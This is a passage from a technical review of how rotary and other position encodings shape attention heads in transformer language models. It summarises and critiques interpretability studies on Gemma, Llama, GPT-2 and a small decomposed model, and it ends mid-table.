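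An experiment by Gu and colleagues supports this reading. In a small model with added position vectors, they removed those vectors from the residual stream at one layer after another. This lowered accuracy more than removing random vectors of the same length did. In a model with both added vectors and RoPE, the difference disappeared after the second layer. They infer that such a model stops using position directions in the residual stream and stores positional structure in W_Q and W_K instead.

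### One head that measures distance

The same group asked which heads hold this positional structure. They trained six-layer transformers, with 16 heads per layer, on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained two trigger words, and the model had to predict which range the distance between them fell in. The RoPE model learned fastest and reached 92.64% accuracy on unseen sequences.

Gu and colleagues then set the output of one head at a time to zero. Removing one particular head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head made little difference. They named this the "single-head deposit pattern" and found it again in an eight-layer model.

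Some of their controls are weaker than others. A model with no position encoding had no such head, but its accuracy on the task was only 3.51%, so it could hardly fall further. The T5 scheme also failed at the task and ALiBi did poorly, which makes their more even results hard to interpret. Added position vectors gave the second-best accuracy, so they are the fairest comparison. In that model, several heads in the early layers mattered and others did not. The result also depends on the task, because a RoPE model that Gu and colleagues trained to count trigger words, regardless of position, had no single critical head.

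In other variants, accuracy stayed close to its best when only one or two heads used RoPE, which suggests that the task needs positional encoding in very few heads. In some of these models, the critical head was in the second or third layer. Adding position vectors to a fully rotary model spread the work over more first-layer heads, but a dominant head reappeared in a deeper layer. Gu and colleagues explain that once one head has learned to measure the distance, training no longer pushes the others to do so.

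They also tested an attention design from DeepSeek that rotates only some of each head's coordinates. No single head was indispensable in that model, which scored 88.34% on the distance task and 97.41% on counting. The fully rotary model scored 69.43% on counting, below the 77.69% of the model with no position encoding, although the paper's text describes RoPE as strong on that task.

Gu and colleagues go further and claim to prove that the pattern is inherent in multiplicative encodings, but their proof is conditional. They show that one head gains an early advantage if the training signal is strong enough, then assume conditions under which that advantage grows from layer to layer. For ALiBi, they construct a batch of examples whose training signals cancel, but this doesn't show that the signals cancel in ordinary batches.

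The ablation is stronger evidence than the proof, though it comes from small models trained on an artificial task. Language models need position information for many purposes at once, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has many heads that attend at fixed distances. When a single head carries the distance information, it is also the head that its static matrix describes least accurately.

### Finding neurons from weights and one text

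Added position vectors make it possible to do much more than classify heads. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) used the first-layer heads of GPT-2 small to work out which neurons respond to the topic or style of the surrounding text. These neurons are in the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token's vector after attention has added to it.

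The method needs to split each key into a content part and a position part, but GPT-2 divides each residual vector by its length before attention, and that length depends on both the token and the position. Gibson therefore fixes the current position n and approximates the key of token x at position i as the sum of two parts. The content part is the key x would have at position n. The position part is the difference between the position vectors at i and n, multiplied by W_K and divided by a typical length. This works because position vectors are nearly orthogonal to token embeddings and change length slowly from one position to the next. The typical length can be off by about 20% for a given token, but this matters little near n, where the position part is small and most first-layer heads put most of their attention.

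A sum of scores becomes a product once softmax exponentiates it, so the attention weight is

A_i = pos_i × content(x_i) / Σ_j pos_j × content(x_j)

Here pos_i comes from the head's position kernel, which is the head's score as a function of distance with content held fixed. Gibson applies softmax to the kernel, so the values pos_i add up to one. The factor content(x_i) depends on the key token and the query but not on the key token's position. For example, if three tokens have pos values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and content factors of 1, 1 and 3, the products are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. Dividing by their sum, 1.4, gives attention weights of 0.36, 0.21 and 0.43. On web text, the approximation typically misplaced about 5% of a head's attention.

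The remaining obstacle is the denominator, which depends on every token in the context. It is a weighted average of the content factors, so it varies little when the weight is spread over many tokens. If a head spreads its kernel evenly over 100 independently drawn tokens, the average varies a tenth as much as a single token's factor. Gibson picked six heads with broad, slowly decaying kernels, measured their denominators on one "calibration text", and treated them as constants for all other texts.

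After that, each earlier token adds a fixed amount, scaled by its pos value, to a neuron's input. The weights and the six constants determine this amount for every vocabulary entry. Gibson calculated these amounts for the current token "the" in the middle of the context window, and kept the neurons for which at least 20 vocabulary entries had a large effect.

For example, neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The tokens that raise its input most include "British", "favour", "centre" and "organisation", and those that lower it most include "favor", "center", "organization" and "Texas". The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so the method can find properties that the text doesn't contain. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or computer code. The published list is a selection, because Gibson used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to label the neurons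 and told it to leave out any that seemed inappropriate or offensive, or whose token lists contained many "glitch tokens" that don't look like common words.

To test the approximation, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 web texts and compared the six heads' actual and predicted effects on each neuron. The median correlation was 0.95, and the median share of unexplained variance was 14%. The predictions were worse for texts with an unusual proportion of common words such as "the" and "of". They were also consistently too low for the Bible on a neuron that responds to religious text. Calibrating on a text of the same kind should reduce such errors.

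### Why a fixed content factor fails under rotation

Gibson notes that the method is even simpler for T5 and ALiBi, where b(τ) gives the position kernel directly, without an approximation for length. RoPE is harder because content(x_i) would have to change with position. In Gibson's example, a rotary head might favour one token over another at even key positions and reverse the preference at odd ones.

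This example uses invented numbers to show the problem. In one plane, the query is (1, 0), token A has key (1, 0) and token B has key (−1, 0). At offset τ, A scores cos τθ and B scores −cos τθ, so A would get exp(2 cos τθ) times the weight B would get at the same position. A frequency of π rotates the plane by half a turn per token, which reproduces Gibson's example. RoPE's frequencies usually go no higher than 1, so the table also includes a plane with frequency 1 and a slower one.

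| Weight of A relative to B | τ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = π | 7.4 | 0.14 | 7.4 | 0.14 | 7.4 | 0.14 | 7.4 |
| θ = 1 | 7.4 | 2.9 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| θ = 0.01 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

For a score to be the product of a position factor and a content factor, the number must be the same all along a row. With θ = π, a query at position 100 favours A at even positions and a query at position 101 favours A at odd ones, because position affects the score only through the offset. The static matrix gives A an advantage of 7.4 everywhere, while averaging the scores over equally many even and odd positions gives no preference. With θ = 1, the preference reverses about every three tokens. In the slow plane, a single content factor works well over short distances, although A's advantage falls to 2.9 at a hundred tokens.

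With RoPE, the neuron method would need a separate list of tokens for each neuron at each offset. RoPE doesn't rotate values, so within one head "British" would push neuron 704 in the same direction at every distance, but the size of that push relative to that of "centre" could change with distance.

Gibson points out that researchers often tacitly assume they can describe a head's function without mentioning position. A rotary head could in principle attend to copies of the current token at even positions and act as an induction head at odd ones. After a preliminary look at Pythia, a family of RoPE models from EleutherAI, Gibson could not rule out that trained heads do something like this.

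## How trained heads use fast and slow frequencies

Whether the static matrix or another shortcut is safe for a trained head depends on which rotary planes it uses. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Federico Barbero and colleagues examined which planes the heads use in Gemma 7B, an open model that Google released in February 2024. Each head has 256 dimensions and therefore 128 rotary planes, with frequencies from 1 down to about 0.0001 radians per token.

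### Which planes have large queries and keys

Within one plane, the dot product of a query and a key can't exceed the product of their lengths, whatever the angle between them. Barbero and colleagues therefore used these lengths to bound each plane's influence. They ran ten Shakespeare quotations through the model, measured the lengths of the queries and keys in every plane, and averaged them over the 16 heads of each layer.

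In every layer, the slowest planes had by far the longest queries and keys. Fast planes had noticeable lengths mainly in the first and last layers. Prompts in Italian, Chinese, Python and arithmetic gave almost the same result. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, had no such pattern, so the rotation probably causes the concentration. Query and key length is also concentrated in the slow planes of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, although its frequency formula uses a base of 500,000 instead of 10,000, which makes its slowest planes far slower than Gemma's.

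*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) measures each plane's contribution to the score instead of the lengths. The contributions are nearly uniform across frequencies with random initial weights, but concentrate on a range of slow ones after training. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the distribution hardly changed between two sets of prompts. In experiments with a small two-layer network, tasks with dependencies over a wider range of distances led the network to use slower planes, which suggests one reason why training favors slow frequencies.

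Long queries and keys in a plane don't prove that the plane affects attention. If every token has the same key in a slow plane, the plane adds nearly the same amount to every nearby token's score, and softmax cancels that shared amount, however large. Averaging over 16 heads also hides any head with the opposite profile.

### Diagonal and previous-token heads

Barbero and colleagues found two heads in Gemma's first layer with unusually large keys in the fast planes. One is a previous-token head, and the other is what they call a diagonal head, in which every token attends to itself. They found another diagonal head in Gemma's last layer, whose vectors also had most of their length in the fastest planes, and a similar head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Large components in the fast planes were a consistent sign that a head attends by position. Li reports the same association for previous-token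 heads in Llama-3-8B.

Barbero and colleagues explain these heads with essentially the construction that Wendler built by hand, but they leave out the one-position turn for a diagonal head. They also prove that a single head with no position encoding can't produce either pattern, though several layers together might.

If Gemma uses the construction, the rotated query and key should point in nearly the same direction, and their score should be close to its upper limit, |q||k|/√d_head. On a short text, a token's score with itself reached roughly 70 to 90% of the limit in the two diagonal heads. In the previous-token head, the previous token's score reached only 18 to 45%, so this head is much less like the construction than the paper's phrase "strikingly similar" suggests. The head still separates neighbouring tokens, because the previous token scored at least 10.6 points more than the current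 one, which gives it about 40,000 times the attention weight.

The purpose of a diagonal head is unclear, since a token's own information is already in its residual stream. Barbero and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that the pattern could be a training "bug".

### A head that looks for apostrophes

One head in Gemma 7B depends on both fast and slow planes. When a token follows an apostrophe, as "m" does in "I'm", the head attends to the apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS). An apostrophe one token back gets a score of about 7, BOS gets about 2, and the remaining scores lie between about 0 and −12.

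According to Barbero and colleagues, the head uses its fastest planes to detect an apostrophe one token back. They trace its default attention to BOS to a single slow plane, plane 119, with a frequency of about 0.0002. In this plane, every token other than BOS has a query of about (−4.1, 11.3) and a key of about (11.2, −3.5), while the BOS key is (−2.5, 1.3). The query's dot product with the key is −85.5 for an ordinary token and 24.9 for BOS. Dividing by √256 = 16 gives contributions of −5.3 and 1.6 to the score. An apostrophe with a total score of 7 must therefore get about 12 points from the other planes.

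A matrix built from only the slow planes would show the default attention to BOS but not the apostrophe rule. The static matrix includes the fast planes, but with their values at distance 0, while the head uses them at distance 1.

### Slow planes still drift

Plane 119 rotates only about a quarter turn over Gemma's context of roughly 8,000 tokens. To show what would happen at longer distances, the table gives dot products, before division by 16, calculated from the published vectors with the one-plane formula. They are not measurements of the model on long texts.

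| Distance in tokens | BOS | Ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | −85 |
| 4,000 | 34 | −140 |
| 8,000 | 21 | −106 |
| 12,000 | −5 | −4 |
| 16,000 | −28 | 101 |

Within the context length Google built the model for, the plane always gives BOS a much higher score than an ordinary token at the same distance. At 12,000 tokens the difference is gone, and at 16,000 the ordinary token scores much higher. A slow-plane matrix that looks reliable on short texts can therefore have the wrong sign on long ones.

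Barbero and colleagues prove a general version of this for a head with a single plane. As distance grows, the plane's angle comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. The tokens in a long enough text can therefore be rearranged so that some other token scores higher than the head's target, which then gets at most half the attention weight. The proof doesn't establish the length at which this starts to happen, and it doesn't cover heads that combine several planes. They consider the single-plane case informative because the large queries and keys often lie in one frequency.

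If Meta had kept the original base of 10,000, the slowest plane in Llama 3 would complete about two turns over a context of 128,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues think the larger base helped because it reduces this rotation. Their remedy, p-RoPE, leaves the slowest planes unrotated.

### Do slow planes carry content?

Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow planes carry the meaning of tokens, because distance affects them least and the model's queries and keys have most of their length there. The apostrophe head is weak evidence for this, because its slow plane only distinguishes BOS from all other tokens.

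An intervention by Chiang and Yogatama (2025), described in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), gives better evidence. They studied retrieval heads, which copy a needed token from earlier in the text, and disabled some of these heads' query and key dimensions in LLaMA-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and OLMo-2. Disabling slow dimensions sharply reduced accuracy on questions about long texts, while disabling fast ones did not. The result may not apply to heads that compare nearby tokens, because fast dimensions are especially unsuitable for matching over long distances.

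*Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) points out that the middle frequencies remain unexplained. In Gemma, the keys in these planes are short on average but not zero, and Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that they could still matter.

### Rotary offset features

Large queries and keys in slow planes can also serve a function largely unrelated to content. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, studied them in Phi-1 (2023), Llama-2-7B (2023) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (2024). For each plane of each head, Jonasson averaged the queries and keys separately over all positions, then calculated how the dot product of the two averages changes with distance. Summing these results over a head's planes gives an approximate position kernel for the head.

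Jonasson calls a plane a rotary offset feature if its contribution at every nonzero distance up to the context length is lower than at distance 0. "Feature" here means a rotary plane within a head, not a direction in the residual stream. The contribution typically starts negative, falls further as distance grows, and then rises without returning to its starting value.

Two conditions follow from the formula |q||k| cos(τθ − φ), where φ is the anticlockwise angle from the average query to the average key. Let L be the context length. The plane must not complete a full turn within the context, because its contribution would then return to the starting value, so θ < 2π/L. The contribution must also fall at first, which requires φ > π. It gets back to the starting value once the plane has turned by 2φ − 2π. Keeping that point beyond the end of the context requires

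φ > π + Lθ/2

The paper's printed formula adds the two angles instead of subtracting them, but the condition on φ is correct only with the minus sign.

In Phi-1, which has 16 rotary planes per head and a context of 2,048 tokens, plane 12 (counting from zero) most consistently has large queries and keys. Its frequency is about 0.001, so it turns by roughly 2 radians over the whole context, and φ must exceed about 4.2 radians, or 239 degrees. In one head that Jonasson examined in detail, this plane contributes about −35 to the unscaled score at distance 0.

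That head attends mainly to the current token and its nearest predecessors. When Jonasson recalculated the kernel without plane 12, it rose by an almost constant amount at distances up to 50, which makes no difference after softmax. At longer distances, the remaining planes sometimes came back into alignment and produced new peaks, so the head would have attended to some faraway tokens. Plane 12, the slow plane, prevents this by lowering the scores at those distances. The static matrix includes the plane's large negative value but not the change with distance that suppresses these peaks.

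The same plane also helps create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention from many later tokens despite carrying little content. In a text of more than 800 tokens, only two keys had a positive dot product with the average query in plane 12, those of an end-of-text marker and the first line break. The head gave much of its attention to these two tokens. Averaging the keys hides this effect because these two barely change the average.

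Gemma's plane 119, which Barbero and colleagues describe as a semantic channel, also meets Jonasson's definition of a rotary offset feature. Based on the rounded vectors they published, the angle from the query to an ordinary key is 4.06 radians, just above the 3.98 required for a context of 8,192 tokens. BOS makes a positive contribution and acts as the sink.

To test the conditions more widely, Jonasson counted a plane as an outlier if its average key had a length of at least 6. In the three models, 28 to 31% of the planes are slow enough to meet the frequency condition, but these planes include 92 to 97% of the outliers. The angle condition allows only about 35% of possible angles, yet it also holds for 66 to 88% of the outliers. Relaxing the angle condition by 0.1 radians raises that share to between 84 and 94%.

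The conditions thus predict where large keys occur, but not how many qualifying planes have them. The calculation also assumes that the developers trained each model at its maximum configured length, which is 163,840 tokens for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Some outliers are in fast planes. In Phi-1's fastest plane, the heads with the largest keys have an angle φ of about 1 radian, which favours the previous token, as in the one-plane example.

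Keeping only the slow planes to study content will therefore probably give misleading results for some heads. The largest entries in the slow-plane matrix may reflect an offset that nearly all tokens share, or the difference between an attention sink and the rest of the text.

### Attention at a fixed distance, whatever the text

Some heads attend at the same distance in any text, which appears as a diagonal line, or slash, in a plot of their attention. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Yuan Cheng and colleagues, January 2026) gives two conditions for this pattern. First, the head's queries must be almost the same for every token, and so must its keys. Second, the rotary planes must reinforce one another at one distance and largely cancel at others.

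Under the first condition, the score is approximately

s(τ) = Σ_t a_t cos(τθ_t − φ_t)

where a_t is the product of the query and key lengths in plane t and φ_t is the angle between them. Neither depends on which tokens are involved. A head with 64 planes therefore needs only 64 lengths and 64 angles to describe its scores at every distance. For a head that truly meets the condition, the position kernel replaces the whole family of query-key matrices.

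Cheng and colleagues looked for such heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 500 long prompts cut to 6,000 tokens. They counted a head if it gave an average attention weight of at least 0.1 to the token at a fixed offset between 0 and 4. That threshold is far above the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly over 6,000 tokens, but a head can meet it with 90% of its attention on other tokens.

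They then replaced the prompts with random tokens from the vocabulary. Most heads kept more than half of their average weight at the chosen offset, and many kept all of it or gained some. Since random tokens have no grammar or meaning, this is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on either. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) uses a related test from Urrutia and colleagues (2025), which shuffles the input tokens. A positional head still attends to the same positions after the shuffle, while a symbolic head follows the tokens to their new positions.

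To check whether queries and keys were nearly constant, Cheng and colleagues collected each head's unrotated queries in one matrix and its unrotated keys in another. If all queries point in the same direction, the square of the largest singular value accounts for the entire sum of squared singular values. In the slash heads of each of the three models, its average share of that sum exceeded 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both. The residual vectors and the weight matrices W_Q and W_K did not have this simple structure on their own.

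In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, all token embeddings share a component in roughly the same direction, and W_Q or W_K amplifies it much more than the rest of the embedding, which makes the queries or keys similar across tokens. Wendler's hand-built head also depends on a component that all tokens share. Qwen2.5 adds a fixed bias vector to each query and key, and Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the similarity in that model to large biases.

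The formula requires both queries and keys to be constant, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. If only the keys are constant, the preferred distance can still vary with the query token, and if only the queries are constant, content can still affect which key scores highest. The lengths of the queries and keys may also vary. Cheng and colleagues report an average relative variation of at most 0.12, but in Gemma's first-layer diagonal head, the upper limits that Barbero and colleagues calculated ranged from 122 to 484 within a few tokens, so either the query or the key must have at least doubled in length.

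To find out which frequencies matter, Cheng and colleagues divided the planes into fast, medium and slow thirds, then left six planes from one third unrotated at a time. The average weight at the chosen offset fell most when the unrotated planes were fast, less when they were medium and least when they were slow. This test measures the effect of the planes' rotation, which is only part of their contribution. With Llama 3's base of 500,000, planes in the slow third turn by only about 0.015 to 1 radian over 6,000 tokens, so leaving them unrotated changes little in any case.

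The paper also states the second condition as a formula. The sum of cos(τθ) over the planes that matter should spike at τ = 0 and be almost flat at all other distances. A suitable angle between query and key then moves the spike to the distance the head prefers. Plots for the three models resemble this shape, but they can't match it closely next to the spike, because frequencies of at most 1 radian per token leave each cosine at 0.54 or more after one step.

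Under these assumptions, Cheng and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces a previous-token head in a simplified two-layer transformer. The model learns a regression task from examples in its prompt, and its second layer then matches inputs with similar ones, as an induction head does. They fix W_K and restrict the first layer's queries and keys to the component that all tokens share, so that layer can attend only by distance. The theorem shows that training finds the useful distance, but it doesn't explain why a full-sized model would make its queries and keys constant.

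Heads with much larger offsets, such as 804, 937 and 1,934 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, have similar properties, and their patterns also persist on random tokens. To detect them, Cheng and colleagues lowered the attention threshold from 0.1 to 0.001, which is five times what each token would receive if attention were spread evenly over 5,000 tokens. The pattern is statistically real, but a head that gives a thousandth of its attention to one distant token may make little use of that token. Cheng and colleagues excluded offsets between 5 and 499 because relations between words at these distances would be hard to distinguish from a purely positional effect.

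### Where absolute position comes from

A head whose scores depend only on distance can still have attention weights that depend on absolute position. Counting positions from 0, a query at position i can attend to i + 1 tokens, so its weight on position j is

A_ij = exp(s(i − j)) / Σ_{d=0}^{i} exp(s(d))

The softmax denominator gains a term with each new position. If all scores are equal, the previous token gets half of the attention at position 1 and a hundredth at position 99. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, identify this effect of the causal mask as one source of absolute position information. The effect is easy to account for because the scores determine the denominator.

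The other source is the positional information that earlier layers write into the residual stream. Some of it probably originates at position 0. The token there can attend only to itself, so its residual vector depends on nothing else in the text. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which place a BOS marker at position 0, Ruscio and colleagues found that this vector was identical across eight prompts at each layer they examined. It was also about 14 times as long as typical vectors later in the text.

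Later tokens can extract position from this constant vector. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly copies 1/(i + 1) of the BOS token's value to position i, so the amount copied depends on the position. The next layer's queries and keys can then use this positional information.

Ruscio and colleagues ran 64 Wikipedia extracts of 256 tokens through each model. They predicted a head's scores from distance alone, allowing a separate value for every distance, and then added the positions of the query and the key as predictors. They used the increase in explained variance to measure the dependence on absolute position. They repeated the measurement after removing the causal mask and again after switching off the rotation, without retraining the models.

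| Model | Unmodified | Without causal mask | Without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 0.0413 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 0.0496 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 0.0391 |

Absolute position explains an extra 1 to 2% of the variance in an average head, but 24% in one Mistral head. Most of the effect occurs at the start of a text. Absolute position explains an extra 25 to 31% for queries at the first five positions, but only 0.3% for queries after position 200. In Llama-3.2-1B, random tokens gave almost the same average as ordinary text, so the effect doesn't depend on meaning.

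Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part that disappears when the mask is removed to the softmax denominator, and the part that remains to the residual stream. This division is doubtful because they define the measure on scores before softmax, and a head's own denominator acts only after that. Removing the mask can therefore change the scores only by changing the residual vectors that earlier layers produce.

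The published proportions also conflict. Without the mask, 12% of the original effect remains in Mistral as a whole, but the layer-by-layer figures start at about 50% and rise to about 90%. The overall proportion is a weighted average of the layers' proportions, so the two results can't come from the same measurements. The other two models have the same problem. The evidence shows that absolute position reaches the scores, but not how much each source contributes.

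Switching off the rotation made the effect two to three times larger. Ruscio and colleagues infer that RoPE partly obscures positional information already in the queries and keys. But a model trained with RoPE works badly without it, and its later layers then receive vectors unlike those in training, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret.

Changing the first token gives more direct evidence for the role of position 0. In Llama-3.2-3B without the mask, replacing the BOS embedding with that of a random token reduced the measure from 0.115 to 0.068 for the first five positions, a fall of 40%. Replacing the vector at position 0 in layer 11 alone, with an average of vectors from the middle of the same prompt, reduced it by 22%, but doing so in every layer increased it by 28%. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that the increase occurs because a normally constant vector now varies between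 prompts, and their regression counts this variation as positional structure.

They could not trace the remaining 60% to any one source. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction in the residual stream that best predicts position lowered the measure by only 3%. Disabling the 52 heads that attend most to the sink lowered it by 8%, less than the 17% from disabling 52 random heads. There is apparently no single direction to subtract before applying W_QK(τ), so predicting a head's attention exactly requires the residual vectors from an actual run of the model.

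## One matrix per distance: decomposing the weights of a small language model

One curve over distance is enough to describe a head whose queries and keys are nearly constant, but most heads also respond to what the tokens are. Bushnaq and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere, draw similar curves for these heads, each for a pair of pieces, one from W_Q and one from W_K. Each piece can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the query or key.

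They trained the model themselves for this purpose. It uses RoPE and has 67 million parameters, four layers with six heads each, 128 dimensions per head and a context of 512 tokens. A complete set for one head would contain 512 query-key matrices, one for each offset from 0 to 511.

### Splitting W_Q and W_K into pieces

The W_Q matrix for a whole layer, with the six heads' matrices stacked on top of one another, is a sum of pieces plus a small remainder. Each piece is the product w rᵀ of two vectors, which the paper calls U and V. The read vector r is a direction in the residual stream, and the write vector w is a direction in query space. For a residual vector x, the piece adds (r · x) w to the query. The number r · x is the piece's activation and depends on the token's content, while w is fixed.

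Unlike singular vectors, the read and write vectors need not be orthogonal, and Bushnaq and colleagues allow more pieces than the matrix has rows. This allows infinitely many ways to divide W_Q, and they train the pieces to find a division in which the model needs only a few for any given token.

To decide which pieces a token needs, they train a second network to predict each piece's causal importance at that token, a number between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means that removing all or part of the piece doesn't change the model's output, whichever other unimportant pieces are removed with it. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both changes nothing but removing one does, so both count as important. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested this condition only with random removals. The newer method also uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging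 removals. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage pieces that are important on too many tokens.

The decomposition splits all 24 weight matrices in the four layers into about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 on average are important at any one position. The detailed analysis covers layer 1 (the second layer), where only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces are in use. Many of these have a recognisable role. For example, the key piece k:290 is active on newlines and end-of-text markers, and k:218 on the word "it".

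Some pieces depend on absolute position. Three key pieces are important almost only on the first few tokens of a text, and two query pieces are active mainly on the tokens right after the first one. RoPE can't cause this, because the activation r · x is computed before the rotation. The read vectors must respond to positional information in the residual stream, similar to what Ruscio and colleagues measured in larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model to label the pieces from sample texts, but its labels did not capture the role of the two query pieces.

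### From pairs of pieces to curves over distance

A write vector has a separate section for each of the six heads. For one head, let w_c be the section that belongs to query piece c and w_d the section that belongs to key piece d. Substituting the two sums of pieces into W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K gives

W_QK(τ) ≈ Σ_c Σ_d (w_cᵀ R_τ w_d) r_c r_dᵀ

The matrix r_c r_dᵀ is the same at every offset. Distance changes only the bracket, which is a single number for each pair of pieces. For a head in the second layer, the family of matrices therefore reduces to 15 × 48 = 720 fixed rank-one matrices, each multiplied by its own function of τ.

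Each curve has the same form as Cheng and colleagues' formula for heads that attend at a fixed distance, Σ_t a_t cos(τθ_t − φ_t), but the lengths and angles come from the two write vectors. The formula, which is only approximate for whole heads, is exact for a pair of pieces because content can only lengthen, shorten or reverse the vector that a piece adds to the query.

Splitting W_QK(τ) by rotary plane needs only 128 fixed matrices for a head of this size, but it spreads a preference for the previous token across 64 separate cosines. A pair of pieces combines the cosines that jointly produce such a preference into one curve over distance.

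### Static Interaction Strength

The number w_cᵀ R_τ w_d isn't yet a usable measure, because the same piece can have different write vectors. Doubling one piece's w and halving its r leaves the piece, w rᵀ, unchanged but doubles the number. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore multiply each write vector by the length of its read vector. This rescaling doesn't change the result, |r| w.

With R_τ between the two scaled vectors, the strength depends on the offset τ. If these vectors are the query and key from the earlier fast-plane example, the strength is cos(τ − 1), which is 1 for the previous token.

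The sign is still arbitrary. Replacing w by −w and r by −r also leaves the piece unchanged, but it turns the curve upside down, so that the previous token gets −1 instead of 1. To choose between the two versions, one has to know whether the activation r · x is usually positive or negative on real text. Bushnaq and colleagues average the activation over the tokens on which the piece is causally important and take the sign of that average, s = 1 or −1. The full measure is

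strength(τ) = (s_c |r_c| w_c)ᵀ R_τ (s_d |r_d| w_d)

In the example, flipping the sign of both vectors of the key piece makes its typical activation negative, so s_d becomes −1 and the original curve returns. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they "cheat slightly" by using data in a measure they call static.

One sign per piece may not be enough. In some decompositions, the researchers noticed pieces that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one on tokens with strongly positive activations and the other on tokens with strongly negative ones. The curve would be upside down for one of the two jobs. They added the penalty on frequently important pieces to separate such jobs, but don't claim it always succeeds.

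Finally, they standardise the strengths within each head by subtracting the mean over all pairs and offsets and dividing by the standard deviation. They argue that differences between heads in average or scale are irrelevant because each head has its own softmax. This is true of a constant that a head adds to all the scores for one query, but not of scale. Doubling scores of 2, 1 and 0 raises the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.87. A standardised curve shows how far a pair stands out from the other pairs in its head, so the same curve can correspond to a large effect on attention in one head and a small effect in another. Subtracting the mean also moves the zero line, so a negative standardised value doesn't always mean that the pair lowers the score.

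### Interaction strength on actual tokens

A second measure, Data-Dependent Interaction Strength, uses the activations of two particular tokens:

(r_c · x_i) (w_cᵀ R_τ w_d) (r_d · x_j)

This is the pair's contribution to the score of key token j for query token i, ignoring the constant √d_head. The contributions of all pairs add up to the score, apart from the remainder that the pieces don't cover. For any prompt, one can remove a single pair, apply softmax again and see how the attention changes.

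The data-dependent strength is the static strength, before standardising, multiplied by one factor for each token, s_c (r_c · x_i)/|r_c| and s_d (r_d · x_j)/|r_d|. The static curve shows the distances at which a pair could affect attention, and the activations determine whether it does in a given text. If the word "it" never appears, pairs containing k:218 have little effect on attention, however high their curves are.

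For its figures, the paper abbreviates the second measure with a formula that omits R_τ. Implementing that formula as written gives each pair's contribution at offset 0, whatever the distance between the tokens.

### Attention to recent tokens

On average, head 1 in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend to it substantially. To find the cause, Bushnaq and colleagues looked at the pieces with the largest weights, query piece q:316 and key piece k:329. These are also the pieces that are most often causally important, q:316 on 96.7% of tokens and k:329 on 99.8%. Their interaction is strongest at small offsets and weak or negative at larger ones, both in head 1 and in other heads.

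Because both pieces are nearly always active, the pair adds a similar curve to almost every query's scores, whatever the tokens are. In Wendler's hand-built previous-token head, a component with the same value at every token has this role. The percentages may overstate how constant the trained pieces are, since a piece can be important on every token and still be several times more active on some than on others. Softmax cancels whatever such a pair adds equally at every distance, so the curve's shape matters much more than its height.

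Bushnaq and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. First, they removed individual query pieces from the model and averaged its attention over a set of prompts. Removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query pieces made no distinguishable difference. This result alone doesn't isolate the pair's effect, because removing q:316 also removes its interactions with all the other key pieces. Because q:316 was the largest query piece, removing it was also the most likely to have an effect.

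The second, more specific test subtracted only the contribution of q:316 and k:329 from the scores on individual prompts. Attention to recent tokens then disappeared in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong. Together, the two tests are good evidence that one pair of pieces produces most of the recent-token attention in this layer. Anyone who studied head 1 alone would find a previous-token head but miss that other heads share its mechanism.

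Bushnaq and colleagues also asked why several heads would attend to the same tokens. They compared the directions in the residual stream that the heads' W_OV matrices read from, weighting each direction by how much real data varies along it. The overlap was about what random matrices would give, or slightly less, so different heads may copy different information from the same recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues call the effect very weak.

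In a later example in the paper, the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.586. Attention in the last layer moves information associated with women to "lost" from "princess", and removing one output piece on that path changes the most likely prediction to "his". Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the transfer to general previous-token attention because the query and key pieces on the path are important on almost every token. But how often a piece matters is weak evidence of how far back it makes a head attend. In the second layer, q:316 is also important on almost every token, yet it helps heads attend to tokens much further away.

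### Attention to punctuation and other boundaries

For those more distant tokens, q:316 interacts with another key piece, k:119, which is active on punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". k:119 is causally important on 16% of tokens. Its interaction with q:316 varies with distance in almost every head, and in several heads it is strongest at larger offsets.

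Bushnaq and colleagues describe different ranges for different heads:

| Head | Recent tokens (q:316 with k:329) | Boundaries (q:316 with k:119) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least weak | A few tokens back |
| 1 | Strongest | The boundary token attends more to itself |
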